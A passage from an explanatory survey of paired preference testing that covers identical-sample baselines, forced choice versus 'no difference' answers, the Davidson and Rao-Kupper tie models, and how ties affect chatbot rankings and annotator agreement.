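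Some of the preferences could be real, because two chips from the same bag may differ in salt or thickness, but this probably explains only a small part of the result. Juice from one batch should vary much less than chips, yet 76% of the American answers and 91% of the Japanese answers in the grapefruit study were preferences. New instructions also can't make two servings more alike, although they may lead people to ignore small differences.

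Tasting order could matter even when the samples are identical, since the first sip leaves an aftertaste. Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear tendency to choose the first juice or the one with the higher-numbered label. This is evidence against a strong order effect shared by everyone, but if some people favor the first sample and others the second, their choices cancel out in the totals. Each participant judged three identical pairs, so a researcher could look for people who chose the same position every time. Kim and colleagues examined a different order effect, from serving the identical pair before or after a pair that differed, and found only occasional, slight effects.

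People might also be embarrassed to admit that two samples taste the same, in which case they should be more willing to admit it anonymously. Jeon and colleagues gave Koreans two "no preference" options and found that only those who answered anonymously chose them significantly less often than Americans. This is the opposite of what we would expect if embarrassment were the cause, but the evidence is weak, because a significant gap in one condition and not in the other doesn't show that anonymity changed their answers.

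People who answer "no preference" can sometimes tell the samples apart. They may notice, for example, that one drink is sweeter but not care. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2015) asked some of the people who had no preference to tell the samples apart, and found that some could and others couldn't.

### An identical pair as a baseline

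If people state preferences between identical samples, a count of preferences between different samples needs a baseline. Suppose a company gives 200 people its current lemonade (A) and a cheaper version (B), and gives another 200 people two cups of the current lemonade, labeled A and B at random.

| Answer | Identical pair | Real pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 80 (40%) | 100 (50%) |
| Prefer B | 80 (40%) | 70 (35%) |
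| No preference | 40 (20%) | 30 (15%) |

When the two samples differed, 85% of people stated a preference, compared with 80% when the samples were identical. Subtracting the percentages for the identical pair from those for the differing pair doesn't give the share of people with real preferences, because it would leave minus 5% preferring B.

A better approach is to assume that some people have a real preference, which they always state, and that everyone else answers as people do on the identical pair. "No preference" fell by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, so a quarter of people have a real preference. The other three-quarters contribute 30% to A, 30% to B and 15% to "no preference". That leaves 20% with a real preference for A and 5% with a real preference for B. So 85% of people stated a preference, but only 25% had a real one. The other 60% answered as they would have with two identical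 cups.

These estimates are rough. With 200 people in each group, the share with a real preference could be anywhere from zero to about half. The company can be more confident that A is ahead, because a gap as large as 100 to 70 would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. People who can't tell the recipes apart should split evenly between them, so the company can work this out without the identical pair, which is useful mainly for estimating how many people have a real preference.

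Running an identical pair alongside every test is expensive. In 2012 Ennis and Ennis proposed that researchers establish an expected rate of preference answers for identical samples in each product category, which they called an identicality norm. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) explains that researchers can use such a norm to detect opposing groups of consumers even when each person takes the test only once. If 45% of people prefer A, 45% prefer B and 10% have no preference, A and B are tied. But if 20% usually have no preference between identical samples, the calculation above suggests that half the people have a real preference and that they are evenly divided. A company that treated A and B as interchangeable could upset a quarter of its customers.

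The norm has to come from people similar to the participants. Suppose that 9% of Japanese participants report no preference between two new juices. Compared with the American rate of 24% for identical samples, this would suggest that about 63% of the participants have a real preference. But the Japanese rate for identical samples is also 9%, so the result gives no sign that anyone has a real preference.

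Christensen and colleagues found that the statistical test Ennis and Ennis had suggested produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. A norm estimated from a small sample is itself uncertain, and a test that ignores this will exaggerate the evidence. The lemonade example shows how much this can matter. A standard chi-squared test adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. If the company treats 40/40/20 as exact, the expected counts for the real pair are 80, 80 and 40, and the total is

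20²/80 + 10²/80 + 10²/40 = 8.75

A total that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If the company instead compares the two groups and allows for chance in both, the total is 4.3, and a total that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. With groups of equal size, treating the norm as exact would produce a statistically significant result for about 22% of pairs with no real difference, instead of the intended 5%.

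In simulations of five chi-squared tests, Christensen and colleagues found two that controlled false positives and were good at detecting real differences with ordinary sample sizes. One can be broken down to answer narrower questions, which is useful because an overall comparison can obscure a clear result. In the lemonade example, the drop in "no preference" from 40 people to 30 could easily be chance (p = 0.19), while A's lead over B probably isn't. The 12% figure combines the two, and also allows for chance in how people split between the identical cups, although the company knows this split should be even.

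Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, fit one model to answers about pairs of different samples and pairs of identical samples, to separate people's preferences from their habits of answering.

### Excluding people who fail

A researcher can also use identical pairs to decide whose answers to keep. In *The power of three*, the market researcher Neil Kalt recommends having people compare two colas twice, in opposite orders, and then compare two cups of the same cola. He would exclude anyone who changes their choice when the order changes, or who states a preference between the identical cups.

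In Kalt's made-up example, 70% of 200 people judge the colas on their merits and favor brand A by 60 to 40. The other 30% split evenly, which narrows the overall result to 57–43. Excluding them restores the 60–40 result but leaves only 140 people. Kalt warns that the smaller sample reduces the test's power, but the exclusion still helps here, because a lead as large as A's would arise by chance about 2% of the time in the smaller group and 5% in the full one. Removing people who answer at random always helps in this way.

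People who state a preference between identical cups may still choose very reliably between cups that differ. If 80% of people stated such a preference, and their votes split evenly on every other pair too, no product could ever win more than 60% of the votes, even in a test of fresh milk against sour milk. Fresh milk would get a larger share than that, so many of these people must be able to judge real differences.

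If failing the identical pair is unrelated to how well people judge, excluding 70% of participants for failing it only discards data and makes the margin of error about 1.8 times as large. Kalt suggests that when at least 60% of people fail his checks, the products are probably too similar for any test to distinguish reliably. But people fail the identical pair at about that rate in most food tests, however different the real products are.

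Excluding participants who state a preference between identical samples can also change the mix of participants. At the rates Hasegawa and colleagues found, excluding people based on a single identical pair would leave 24 of 100 Americans and 9 of 100 Japanese participants. The result would mostly reflect American tastes.

Passing doesn't prove much either, since a bored participant who answers "no preference" to everything will pass. Participants can also pass and still be biased. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) showed this with 256 people and orange juices that were hard to tell apart. It examined a test that serves three samples, two of them identical, and excludes people who prefer one of the identical samples to the other. People tended to disfavor whichever sample seemed different from the other two. With two cups of A and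 one of B, this bias looks like a preference for A. Repeating the test with two cups of B and one of A would expose the bias, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that the test is not valid without this repeat.

Lam and colleagues, at the sensory research company Compusense, compared several of these designs by having 90 consumers judge regular and lightly salted potato chips, and fruit drinks with 7% and 8% sugar. Each person took three kinds of test. One used a pair of different samples followed by a pair of identical ones, another used three samples of which two were identical, and the third used two identical pairs served together. Fewer than 30% of people answered "no preference" in any of them.

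People often changed their preference from one kind of test to another, even if they were consistent within the three-sample or four-sample test. Excluding inconsistent people would therefore leave a different group depending on the design. The totals were steadier. The saltier chips and the sweeter drink led in every kind of test, although Lam and colleagues reported in their preliminary results that only two of these leads were statistically significant. The researchers suggest relying on totals when products differ only slightly, which seems wiser than trying to identify the few reliable people.

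### Identical answers in AI studies

Researchers who collect judgments of AI outputs have mostly used identical pairs to catch people who aren't reading. In Qiu and colleagues' study of similarity ratings, each of the eight annotators saw two pairs with the same chatbot answer on both sides. They gave the maximum similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgments, and the other two were one point lower.

The annotators were rating similarity, so the result doesn't show how often people would prefer one of two identical texts, but it does suggest that they would notice the match. Readers can compare two texts word by word, a check that isn't possible with two sips of juice. An identical pair of texts is therefore a reasonable attention check but a poor baseline, because nearly everyone who reads both will call it a tie or assume there is an error on the page.

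Other attention checks don't ask for a preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, had annotators say which version placed the advertisement earlier and copy out its text, and it replaced failed judgments with new ones. This is fairer than excluding people for stating a preference, because any careful reader can find the right answers. Exclusions can be substantial, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

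In Google's AB listening tests, listeners can answer "about the same", so playing them the same recording twice would show how often they report a difference when there is none. One identical pair for each of about 250 listeners would be enough to estimate a rate near 20% to within five percentage points.

For text, the nearest equivalent to two cigarettes from one production run is two answers that the same chatbot gave to the same question. One answer may be better than the other, so a preference between them isn't a mistake or a reason to exclude anyone. But the rate of ties would still be a useful baseline. If people call 18% of pairs a tie both when the two answers come from the old version of a chatbot and when one comes from the new version, the tie rate is no evidence that answers from different versions differ more than answers from the same version.

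Identical pairs could also help explain why some annotators call many more ties than others. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports that individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and that annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. It suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. But an annotator who never calls a tie may notice smaller differences or may just be reluctant to call ties. Including several identical pairs in each annotator's work would help distinguish these explanations, provided the items are hard to recognize as identical. An annotator who notices small differences should call most of those pairs ties, while one who is reluctant to call ties would keep picking winners.

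## Forced choice and the "no difference" answer

Annotators differ widely in how readily they answer "no difference", so some researchers remove that option and make everyone choose. Others object that a person who sees no difference can then only guess. The two sides disagree mainly about whether undecided people's forced choices contain any information.

### The case for each format

People can sometimes detect differences without being aware of it. Peirce and Jastrow (1885), in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, tested the theory that a difference below a certain size produces no distinguishable sensation. They judged which of two nearly equal pressures was greater, answered every time, and noted how confident they were. Even when they had no confidence, they were right more often than chance. If they had been free to answer "no difference", those judgments would not have been recorded.

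People may also be poor judges of when a difference is too small for them to notice. *The Psychophysics of Movement* describes experiments in which those who thought they could perceive the smallest differences tended to be the worst observers. A "no difference" answer therefore partly reflects a person's confidence, which may have little to do with how well they perceive differences.

Participants can also use a third answer to avoid effort. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) collected 34,608 forced choices between images that software had redrawn in the style of another picture. The researchers left out "no preference" so that participants couldn't give up early on a difficult decision.

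However, forcing a choice mixes guesses with real judgments, and nobody can separate them afterwards. It may also tire participants. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) let participants answer "not sure", citing earlier work on image compression in which that option reduced stress and fatigue. It also cites a hearing study that concluded forced choice might make comparisons less efficient.

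Peirce and Jastrow's result doesn't apply directly to preferences. In their experiment, one pressure really was greater, so people could faintly sense a real difference. But people comparing two options may notice a difference and not care about it, in which case they have no faint preference to reveal. Researchers could find out how often undecided people do have a faint preference by making them choose anyway and then retesting them, as described earlier.

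### The indecision model

In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) model how people reach these answers. They developed the model for tasks such as judging which of two patterns has more contrast, but the same steps can describe a preference.

First, each item makes an impression on the rater, and its strength varies from one occasion to the next. The rater compares the two impressions:

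D = S₂ − S₁

S₁ is the impression from the item presented first, and S₂ is the impression from the second. Both follow a bell curve, so D does too.

Second, the rater judges by comparing D with two boundaries, δ₁ and δ₂. The first item seems better if D is below δ₁, and the second seems better if D is above δ₂. If D falls between the boundaries, the rater can't tell which is better. This band of indecision need not be centered on zero, so a rater may need a larger advantage to choose the second item than to choose the first.

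Third, the rater turns the judgment into one of the permitted answers. An undecided rater answers "no difference" if that option is available. In a forced choice, the rater has to guess, and may guess "first" much more or less than half the time. The full model also allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong key.

Suppose that the perceived difference between two voices varies with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.25 in favor of voice A. Raters are undecided whenever it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In 1,000 comparisons with a third answer, they would choose A 401 times, B 227 times and "no difference" 372 times. The result of a forced choice would depend on what they did in those 372 cases:

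| What undecided raters do | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow their slightest leaning | 599 | 401 |
| Toss a fair coin | 587 | 413 |
| Pick the first voice 80% of the time, with A first | 699 | 301 |
| Pick the first voice 80% of the time, with A second | 476 | 524 |

When raters have a strong habit of guessing "first", the order of the voices decides which one wins. If each voice comes first equally often, the average returns to 587, but researchers who study individual raters or single pairs still have a problem. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* (García-Pérez, 2014) describes a further distortion. When researchers analyze each order separately, biased guessing can make a person's answers change more sharply as the difference between the items grows, so the person appears more sensitive to differences than they are.

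Forcing undecided raters to choose recovers little information, even if they have faint leanings. In the example, those leanings favor A in only 53% of the undecided cases, so counting them as full votes adds more noise than information. To detect A's lead equally reliably, a forced-choice test would need about 25% more judgments than a test that offered a "no difference" answer and dropped the ties. If undecided raters chose at random, it would need about 59% more.

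A "no difference" answer loses too much information if raters use it very often. If the items are nearly equal and impressions follow a bell curve, forced choice is more efficient once raters would call more than about 78% of pairs ties, provided that undecided raters follow their leanings rather than guess. In ordinary taste tests, people choose "no difference" much less often than that, even when the samples are identical.

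### Tests of the model

According to García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, most early perception researchers used a three-answer format, but it fell out of use after the arrival of signal detection theory, which treats every judgment as a comparison with a single cutoff. Nobody had compared it with the two-answer formats, so they generated 2,000 sets of true values for the model and simulated 880 comparisons for each set and format. They then checked how well they could recover the true values from the answers.

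The three-answer format was the most accurate and forced choice the least. A format in which raters said only whether the two items were the same or different fell in between. It loses the direction of each difference but doesn't mix judgments with guesses. Forced choice was especially bad at recovering the width of the band, because a rater who is never undecided can give almost the same answers as one who is often undecided and guesses with a bias.

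The simulated observers were unusually well suited to a third answer. Each boundary lay between 2 and 4 units from zero, while D had a standard deviation of only 1.4, so they would have been undecided about at least 84% of identical pairs. They also guessed whenever undecided, because the model requires it. The simulation is good evidence that guesses do damage if undecided people really guess, but it can't show whether people guess when undecided.

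The researchers also applied the model to published data, including two observers' comparisons of vertical and horizontal lines in both formats. A vertical line tends to look longer than a horizontal line of the same length. When the observers could say that the lines looked equal, a model in which orientation had no effect on perceived length fitted their answers very badly. When they had to choose, the same incorrect model fitted almost as well as the correct one, because their choices could also be explained if they often saw no difference and tended to guess in favor of the vertical line. The researchers could rule this out only by assuming that the observers were never undecided.

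The same ambiguity could arise when a company gives people a forced choice between a familiar product and a new one. If more people choose the familiar product, that might be because they like it more, or because many of them notice no difference and pick what they know.

The strongest evidence against the indecision model comes from *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019). Participants judged whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to an imagined point on the right. In other trials the imagined point was on the left, which reversed the correct answer for the same tilt. A person who saw the pattern as rotated would therefore switch answers between the two kinds of trial, while a person who favored the answer "up" would keep giving it. Of 32 participants, 30 had a bias in what they saw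 and 15 had a bias toward an answer.

For the 19 data sets with a bias toward one answer, Linares and colleagues compared the indecision model with a simpler one. In the simpler model, people are never undecided but may require more evidence for "up" than for "down". This model did better in 18 of the 19 cases on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A reduced version of the indecision model, with the band centered on zero, did worse in all 19.

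This is evidence against a wide band of pure guessing, which should have left a flat stretch in the data where answers didn't depend on the tilt. It is weaker evidence against a narrow band. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that two-answer data often fit both kinds of model almost equally well, and the penalty for extra parameters then favors the simpler model. Participants had no third answer, so the experiment couldn't show how often they would have used one. They were also judging tilt, and people may be undecided more often when judging which of two things they prefer.

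### Two models of ties

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, so researchers who offer a "no difference" answer have to decide how to handle it. Two extensions of the model that allow ties, from 1967 and 1970, are still in common use. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both to chatbot rankings. They are easiest to write in terms of an item's strength, π = e^s, where s is its Bradley-Terry score. Without ties, A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B).

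Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the reasoning behind each extension. Rao and Kupper supposed that some judges' perception isn't sharp enough to detect small differences. A judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, which gives:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + θπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (π_B + θπ_A)

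P(tie) = (θ² − 1)π_Aπ_B / ((π_A + θπ_B)(π_B + θπ_A))

A larger θ means a higher threshold and more ties. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson started from a principle known as Luce's choice axiom. It requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, which is not the case in the Rao-Kupper model. He added the condition that the chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

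P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(B wins) = π_B / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

When ν is 0, this model also reduces to Bradley-Terry. Some papers, including Chen and colleagues', use 2ν where these formulas have ν, so values of ν are directly comparable only between papers that define it the same way.

Suppose that A has a strength of 4 and B a strength of 1. Without ties, A would win 80% of the time. With ν = 1 in Davidson's model and θ = 2 in Rao and Kupper's, two equally strong items would tie a third of the time in either model. For strengths of 4 and 1, Davidson's model gives A a win rate of 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 57%, and Rao and Kupper's gives 4 / (4 + 2), or 67%:

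| | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 11% | 22% |

A single pair can't show which model is right, because either model can reproduce any three percentages exactly. For example, a result of 57%, 14% and 29% implies that A is 4 times as strong as B under Davidson's model and 2.8 times as strong under Rao and Kupper's. Very unequal pairs would help distinguish the models. At strengths of 100 and 1, Davidson's model predicts ties 9% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Rao and Kupper's.

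The original papers don't settle the matter. Agresti (1992) notes that both used the same 1958 experiment as an example, as did a third paper that added ties to Thurstone's model.

### Dropping, splitting or modeling ties

In practice, many researchers leave ties out or count each one as half a win for both items. For strengths of 4 and 1, A's win rate then depends on the method as well as on the model that produced the answers:

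| Treatment of ties | Answers follow Davidson | Answers follow Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 86% |
| Split them equally | 71% | 78% |
| Fit the correct model and calculate π_A / (π_A + π_B) | 80% | 80% |

Dropping ties estimates A's share among people who state a preference. Under Davidson's model, this equals the Bradley-Terry probability of 80%, because ties remove the same proportion of wins from A and B. Under Rao and Kupper's model, a larger share of B's wins than of A's are too narrow to pass the threshold, so dropping ties exaggerates A's lead.

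The size of the exaggeration depends on how readily raters call ties. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, the Rao-Kupper threshold affects both how many ties there are and which item wins the remaining comparisons. If more cautious raters had a θ of 5 instead of 2, they would call ties 51% of the time, and A's share of the remaining votes would rise from 86% to 90%. Two teams could therefore report different win rates for the same items only because one team's raters called ties more readily.

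Splitting ties estimates the result of a forced choice in which everyone without a preference tosses a fair coin. More ties pull this estimate toward 50%, so the cautious raters would lower it from 78% to 70%. But splitting preserves the gap between the percentage of all raters who prefer A and the percentage who prefer B. This suits a company that wants to know the balance of opinion among all its customers, including those with no preference.

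Fitting a model estimates the strengths themselves. In Rao and Kupper's model, 80% is also what a forced choice would give if every undecided rater followed their slightest leaning. Davidson's model includes no assumption about what raters who report a tie would choose if they had to, so its 80% describes only those who state a preference.

Researchers who need only a ranking can often split ties safely. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) reports that, when every pair is compared equally often, Davidson's model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* also accepts half-wins as practical for estimating strengths, though not the probabilities of particular results. But splitting ties can make the estimated differences in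 strength much smaller. With the Davidson figures above, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the split votes would make A 2.5 times as strong as B instead of 4 times.

A model of ties can also fit badly. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared four ways of handling ties in results from machine-learning algorithms: counting a tie as a win for both sides, counting it as half a win each, dropping it, and fitting Davidson's model. Davidson's model did worst, which surprised the researchers. One of their two measures, WAIC, can only compare models that predict the same data, and dropping ties or turning them into wins changes the data. But Davidson's model also did worse when the researchers checked its predictions against the results. With human raters, one likely problem is that the basic versions of both models use a single value of ν or θ for everyone,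 although some people call many more ties than others.

Market researchers sometimes split the "no preference" votes in proportion to the other votes, and sometimes equally. The trade magazine Quirk's describes both methods. Proportional splitting gives the same percentages as dropping ties but can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the earlier lemonade example, A's lead of 100 to 70 would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the company drops the 30 people with no preference, and 4% if it splits them equally. If it splits them in proportion and then treats all 200 votes as real, the figure falls below 2%, because the calculation includes 30 preferences that nobody expressed. Quirk's also gives a test that uses all three answers and is nearly equivalent to dropping the ties.

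### Bias from splitting, and the food-testing standard

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk used 10,000 simulated experiments to measure the effect of splitting. Neighboring items were one unit apart, which means the better one was preferred 75% of the time. When a "no difference" answer was available, the simulated observers chose it whenever the difference fell below a randomly varying threshold that averaged 0.7 units.

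The "no difference" answer narrowed the confidence intervals, but it also biased the estimated differences toward zero, and the bias outweighed the gain in precision. If the threshold applies to the perceived difference, a true difference of one unit would be estimated as roughly 0.9. Collecting more judgments would narrow the interval further without removing the bias.

Fitting a model of ties could remove the bias. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say this would require extra judgments of identical pairs, to learn how often people call a tie when there is no difference. Their software can't fit such a model, so they recommend forced choice to anyone using it. But the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models can estimate θ and ν from ordinary pairs, though identical pairs would be a useful check on them.

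The simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk and by García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana favor opposite formats largely because they make opposite assumptions about guessing. In Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk's simulation, observers making a forced choice always followed even their slightest leaning. If they had guessed at random whenever that leaning was below the threshold, forced choice would have had the same bias as splitting, with wider confidence intervals.

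Food testers can use either format under ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012 edition, no longer current). If they use forced choice, they should instruct people without a preference to pick a sample at random, and those people can note their lack of preference in the comments. People who follow this instruction ignore any faint leaning, so the main advantage of forced choice is lost. The standard also requires researchers to serve the samples in each order equally often, which prevents a shared habit of picking the first sample from favoring one product.

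The standard notes that researchers who offer a "no preference" option typically split those votes between the products in some way. It tells them to report the percentage of these answers in any case, and to consider it before acting on the result. This seems sensible because, as explained earlier, that percentage can help reveal opposing groups of customers.

### When to use each format

Forced choice is the better format when raters are likely to perceive more than they realize, as trained listeners might when comparing two recordings for faint noise. Researchers should tell these raters to follow even their slightest leaning, and should present each item first equally often. Forced choice also makes sense when raters are paid by the comparison and could save effort by answering "no difference", or when they would call nearly every pair a tie. Researchers who want distances between items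 but can't fit a model of ties should prefer forced choice to splitting ties, provided they have reason to think undecided raters won't just guess.

A "no difference" option is better than a forced choice when the number of people without a preference affects the decision, as it does for a company that hopes customers won't notice a cheaper recipe. It is also better when researchers study individual raters or have only a few, since one person's guessing habits can then distort the result. Researchers should publish the count of each answer so that others can drop, split or model the ties. They should also check whether a few raters account for most of the ties, because a single tie rate would describe such a group poorly.

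Researchers can get some of the benefits of both formats by making people choose and then asking whether they were guessing, much as Peirce and Jastrow recorded confidence after each judgment. However, ASTM advises against asking anything beyond the preference question, because the first answer may bias later ones. Someone who has just picked a winner may also not want to admit to guessing. Researchers could measure this effect by giving a random half of the raters the ordinary three-answer format and comparing how many of them report no preference with how many in the other half say they guessed.

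## Ties and graded answers in comparisons of AI outputs

People who compare chatbot answers are often allowed to call a tie. Published estimates of how often they do so range from about 11% to 40%, partly because researchers study different chatbots and count ties differently.

Much of the data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed chatbots, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three collections of its votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search the web, and 30,000 on chatbots that interpret images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each collection were ties. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated the tie rate for each pair of chatbots on the site and found a median of only 11.4%.

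Lee's median gives every pair of chatbots equal weight, however many votes the pair received. It covers only 34 pairs, each with at least 200 votes that named a winner. Most pairs were unevenly matched, and in the median pair the better chatbot won about 82% of those votes. Ties were more common between closely matched chatbots, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of those votes.

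Uneven contests can't explain the whole gap, since the tie rate was below 23% for nine out of ten of Lee's pairs. Another likely cause is the option to vote that both answers are bad. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Lee says whether they counted these votes as ties on Chatbot Arena. If only Tang and colleagues did, that could explain much of the remaining difference. The two analyses may also cover different chatbots and periods. Researchers should report "tie" and "both are bad" separately, because a developer would respond very differently to two good answers than to two useless ones.

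### What a tie says about the chatbots

Chatbot rankings often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A chatbot's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and the change is larger when the result is more surprising. A tie counts as half a win. Suppose a chatbot has a 75% chance of winning according to its rating, and the largest possible change is 32 points. It gains 8 points for a win, but drops 24 for a loss and 8 for a tie. After a tie, its opponent gains those 8 points, so the two ratings move closer together.

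This makes sense if a tie is evidence that the chatbots are equally able. Tang and colleagues tested that assumption by going through the votes in order and predicting each result from the ratings so far. They did this with Elo and three other rating systems, then repeated it without updating the ratings after ties. The systems still had to predict ties, but their predictions improved by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, in relative terms. Elo's accuracy on the image chatbots, for example, rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no improvement.

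Tang and colleagues conclude that most ties don't indicate equal ability, but ignoring ties might help even if they do indicate it. If 35% of votes are ties, counting them as half-wins shrinks the estimated gaps between closely matched chatbots by about 35%, but by a rough calculation it shrinks the random fluctuations in their Elo ratings by only about 19%. Ignoring ties therefore makes real gaps easier to distinguish from random fluctuations. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with its own model of ties, gained the least from ignoring them, which fits this explanation.

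Their evidence about the questions is more direct. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely as usual on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If the usual tie rate is 35%, the rate on these questions would be nearly 50%. Any competent chatbot can name the capital of France, so there is little reason to prefer one correct answer to another. The most subjective questions produced fewer ties than usual, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing.

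The gap between two chatbots' ratings, in contrast, made almost no difference to the tie rate. Ties were slightly rarer only among the widest tenth of gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. This seems to contradict Lee, who found a clear negative correlation (−0.575) between a pair's tie rate and the size of the winner's lead.

Both results can hold, because a moderate difference in ability should barely affect the tie rate. The table shows what the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models predict if equally good chatbots tie 35% of the time:

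| Better chatbot's share of votes for a winner | Ties, Davidson | Ties, Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 65% | 34% | 33% |
| 82% | 29% | 26% |

Most contests in Tang and colleagues' data were probably near the top of this table. When a contest had a winner, their rating systems picked it only about 61% to 70% of the time, so the better chatbot rarely had a large advantage. Lee's median pair is in the bottom row, and such uneven pairs make an effect of closeness much easier to detect. The drop Lee found, from 21% to 11%, is steeper than either model predicts (to about 15–17%), so something else may also have differed between the close and uneven pairs.

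A single tie is weak evidence that two chatbots are equally able, because it may only mean that the question was easy. If researchers split ties, the win rate therefore depends on how many questions are easy. Suppose that chatbot A beats B 70% of the time on hard questions and always ties with it on easy ones. If 20% of questions are easy, splitting the ties gives A a win rate of 66%. If 60% are easy, the win rate falls to 58%, although neither chatbot has changed. Dropping the ties gives 70% in both cases, which better measures which chatbot is more capable. But someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions might care more about the 58%, because it reflects how rarely the choice matters.

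### How ties change agreement figures

Ties also complicate agreement, because one person may call a tie where another picks a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged AI-written research proposals on ten topics. For each topic, they ranked four proposals on novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, and could rank proposals as equal. These rankings supplied 150 comparisons between the system under test and three others. The researchers gave the same answer in 44% of comparisons and opposite answers in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

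The same answers can produce very different agreement rates, depending on how researchers treat that 46%. The last column shows the agreement rate expected by chance if one person called ties half the time, the other a tenth of the time, and both otherwise picked winners at random.

| Counting rule | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only identical answers count as agreement | 44% | 28% |
| A tie against a winner counts as half | 67% | 53% |
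| Leave out comparisons with a tie | 73–81% | 50% |
| Only opposite answers count as disagreement | 90% | 78% |

The third row is a range because the study doesn't give the number of comparisons that both people called ties.

The 90% rate of answers that didn't contradict each other is weak evidence of agreement, because someone who called every comparison a tie would score 100%. On clarity, the two people never gave opposite answers, but they gave the same answer only 20% of the time. The 44% rate of identical answers, however, understates how much they agreed. One of them called ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, and the other in at most 17%. They seem to have differed more in how large a difference they needed before naming a winner than in which proposals they liked. With only two people and ten topics, the true rate of identical answers could be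 anywhere from 30% to 58%.

One annotator's habits can also distort comparisons between people and AI judges. Two AI judges in this study gave the same answer as the human annotators about 64% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 44% of the time. The AI judges rarely called ties, so they could match the annotator who also rarely did, whereas the two humans differed greatly in how often they called ties. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean that the AI judges were better at predicting human opinion than another human would be.

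Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used the half-credit rule to compare one annotator's choices between chatbot answers with the majority choice of three others, and reported 62.7% agreement. Under this rule, people who pick winners at random agree at least half the time, and more often if they also call many ties. About 31% of the direct comparisons in the study were ties. If individual annotators called ties at that rate, chance agreement would be about 55%, so the reported agreement is only about eight points above chance.

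Researchers could avoid most of this confusion by publishing how often each combination of answers occurred. For two annotators choosing between A, B and a tie, this is a table of nine numbers, from which readers can calculate any of these rates.

### Comparing answers or rating them separately

Separate ratings can also produce ties, when two answers get the same mark. Bansal and colleagues had people rate answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7, and also collected direct comparisons of the same answers. Across 500 pairs, the ratings produced ties 41% of the time, compared with 31% for direct comparisons. Annotators rated most answers above the midpoint of 4 and gave many the maximum, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

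The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. In most of these cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

Much of the inconsistency probably reflects ordinary disagreement between annotators rather than an effect of the format. Judgments in the two formats agreed about 63% of the time under the half-credit rule, almost exactly the rate at which one annotator agreed with three others within the comparison format. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to collect each kind of judgment twice and check whether judgments agree less often across formats than within each format.

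The format did seem to matter in some cases. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. This resembles the preference reversals described earlier.

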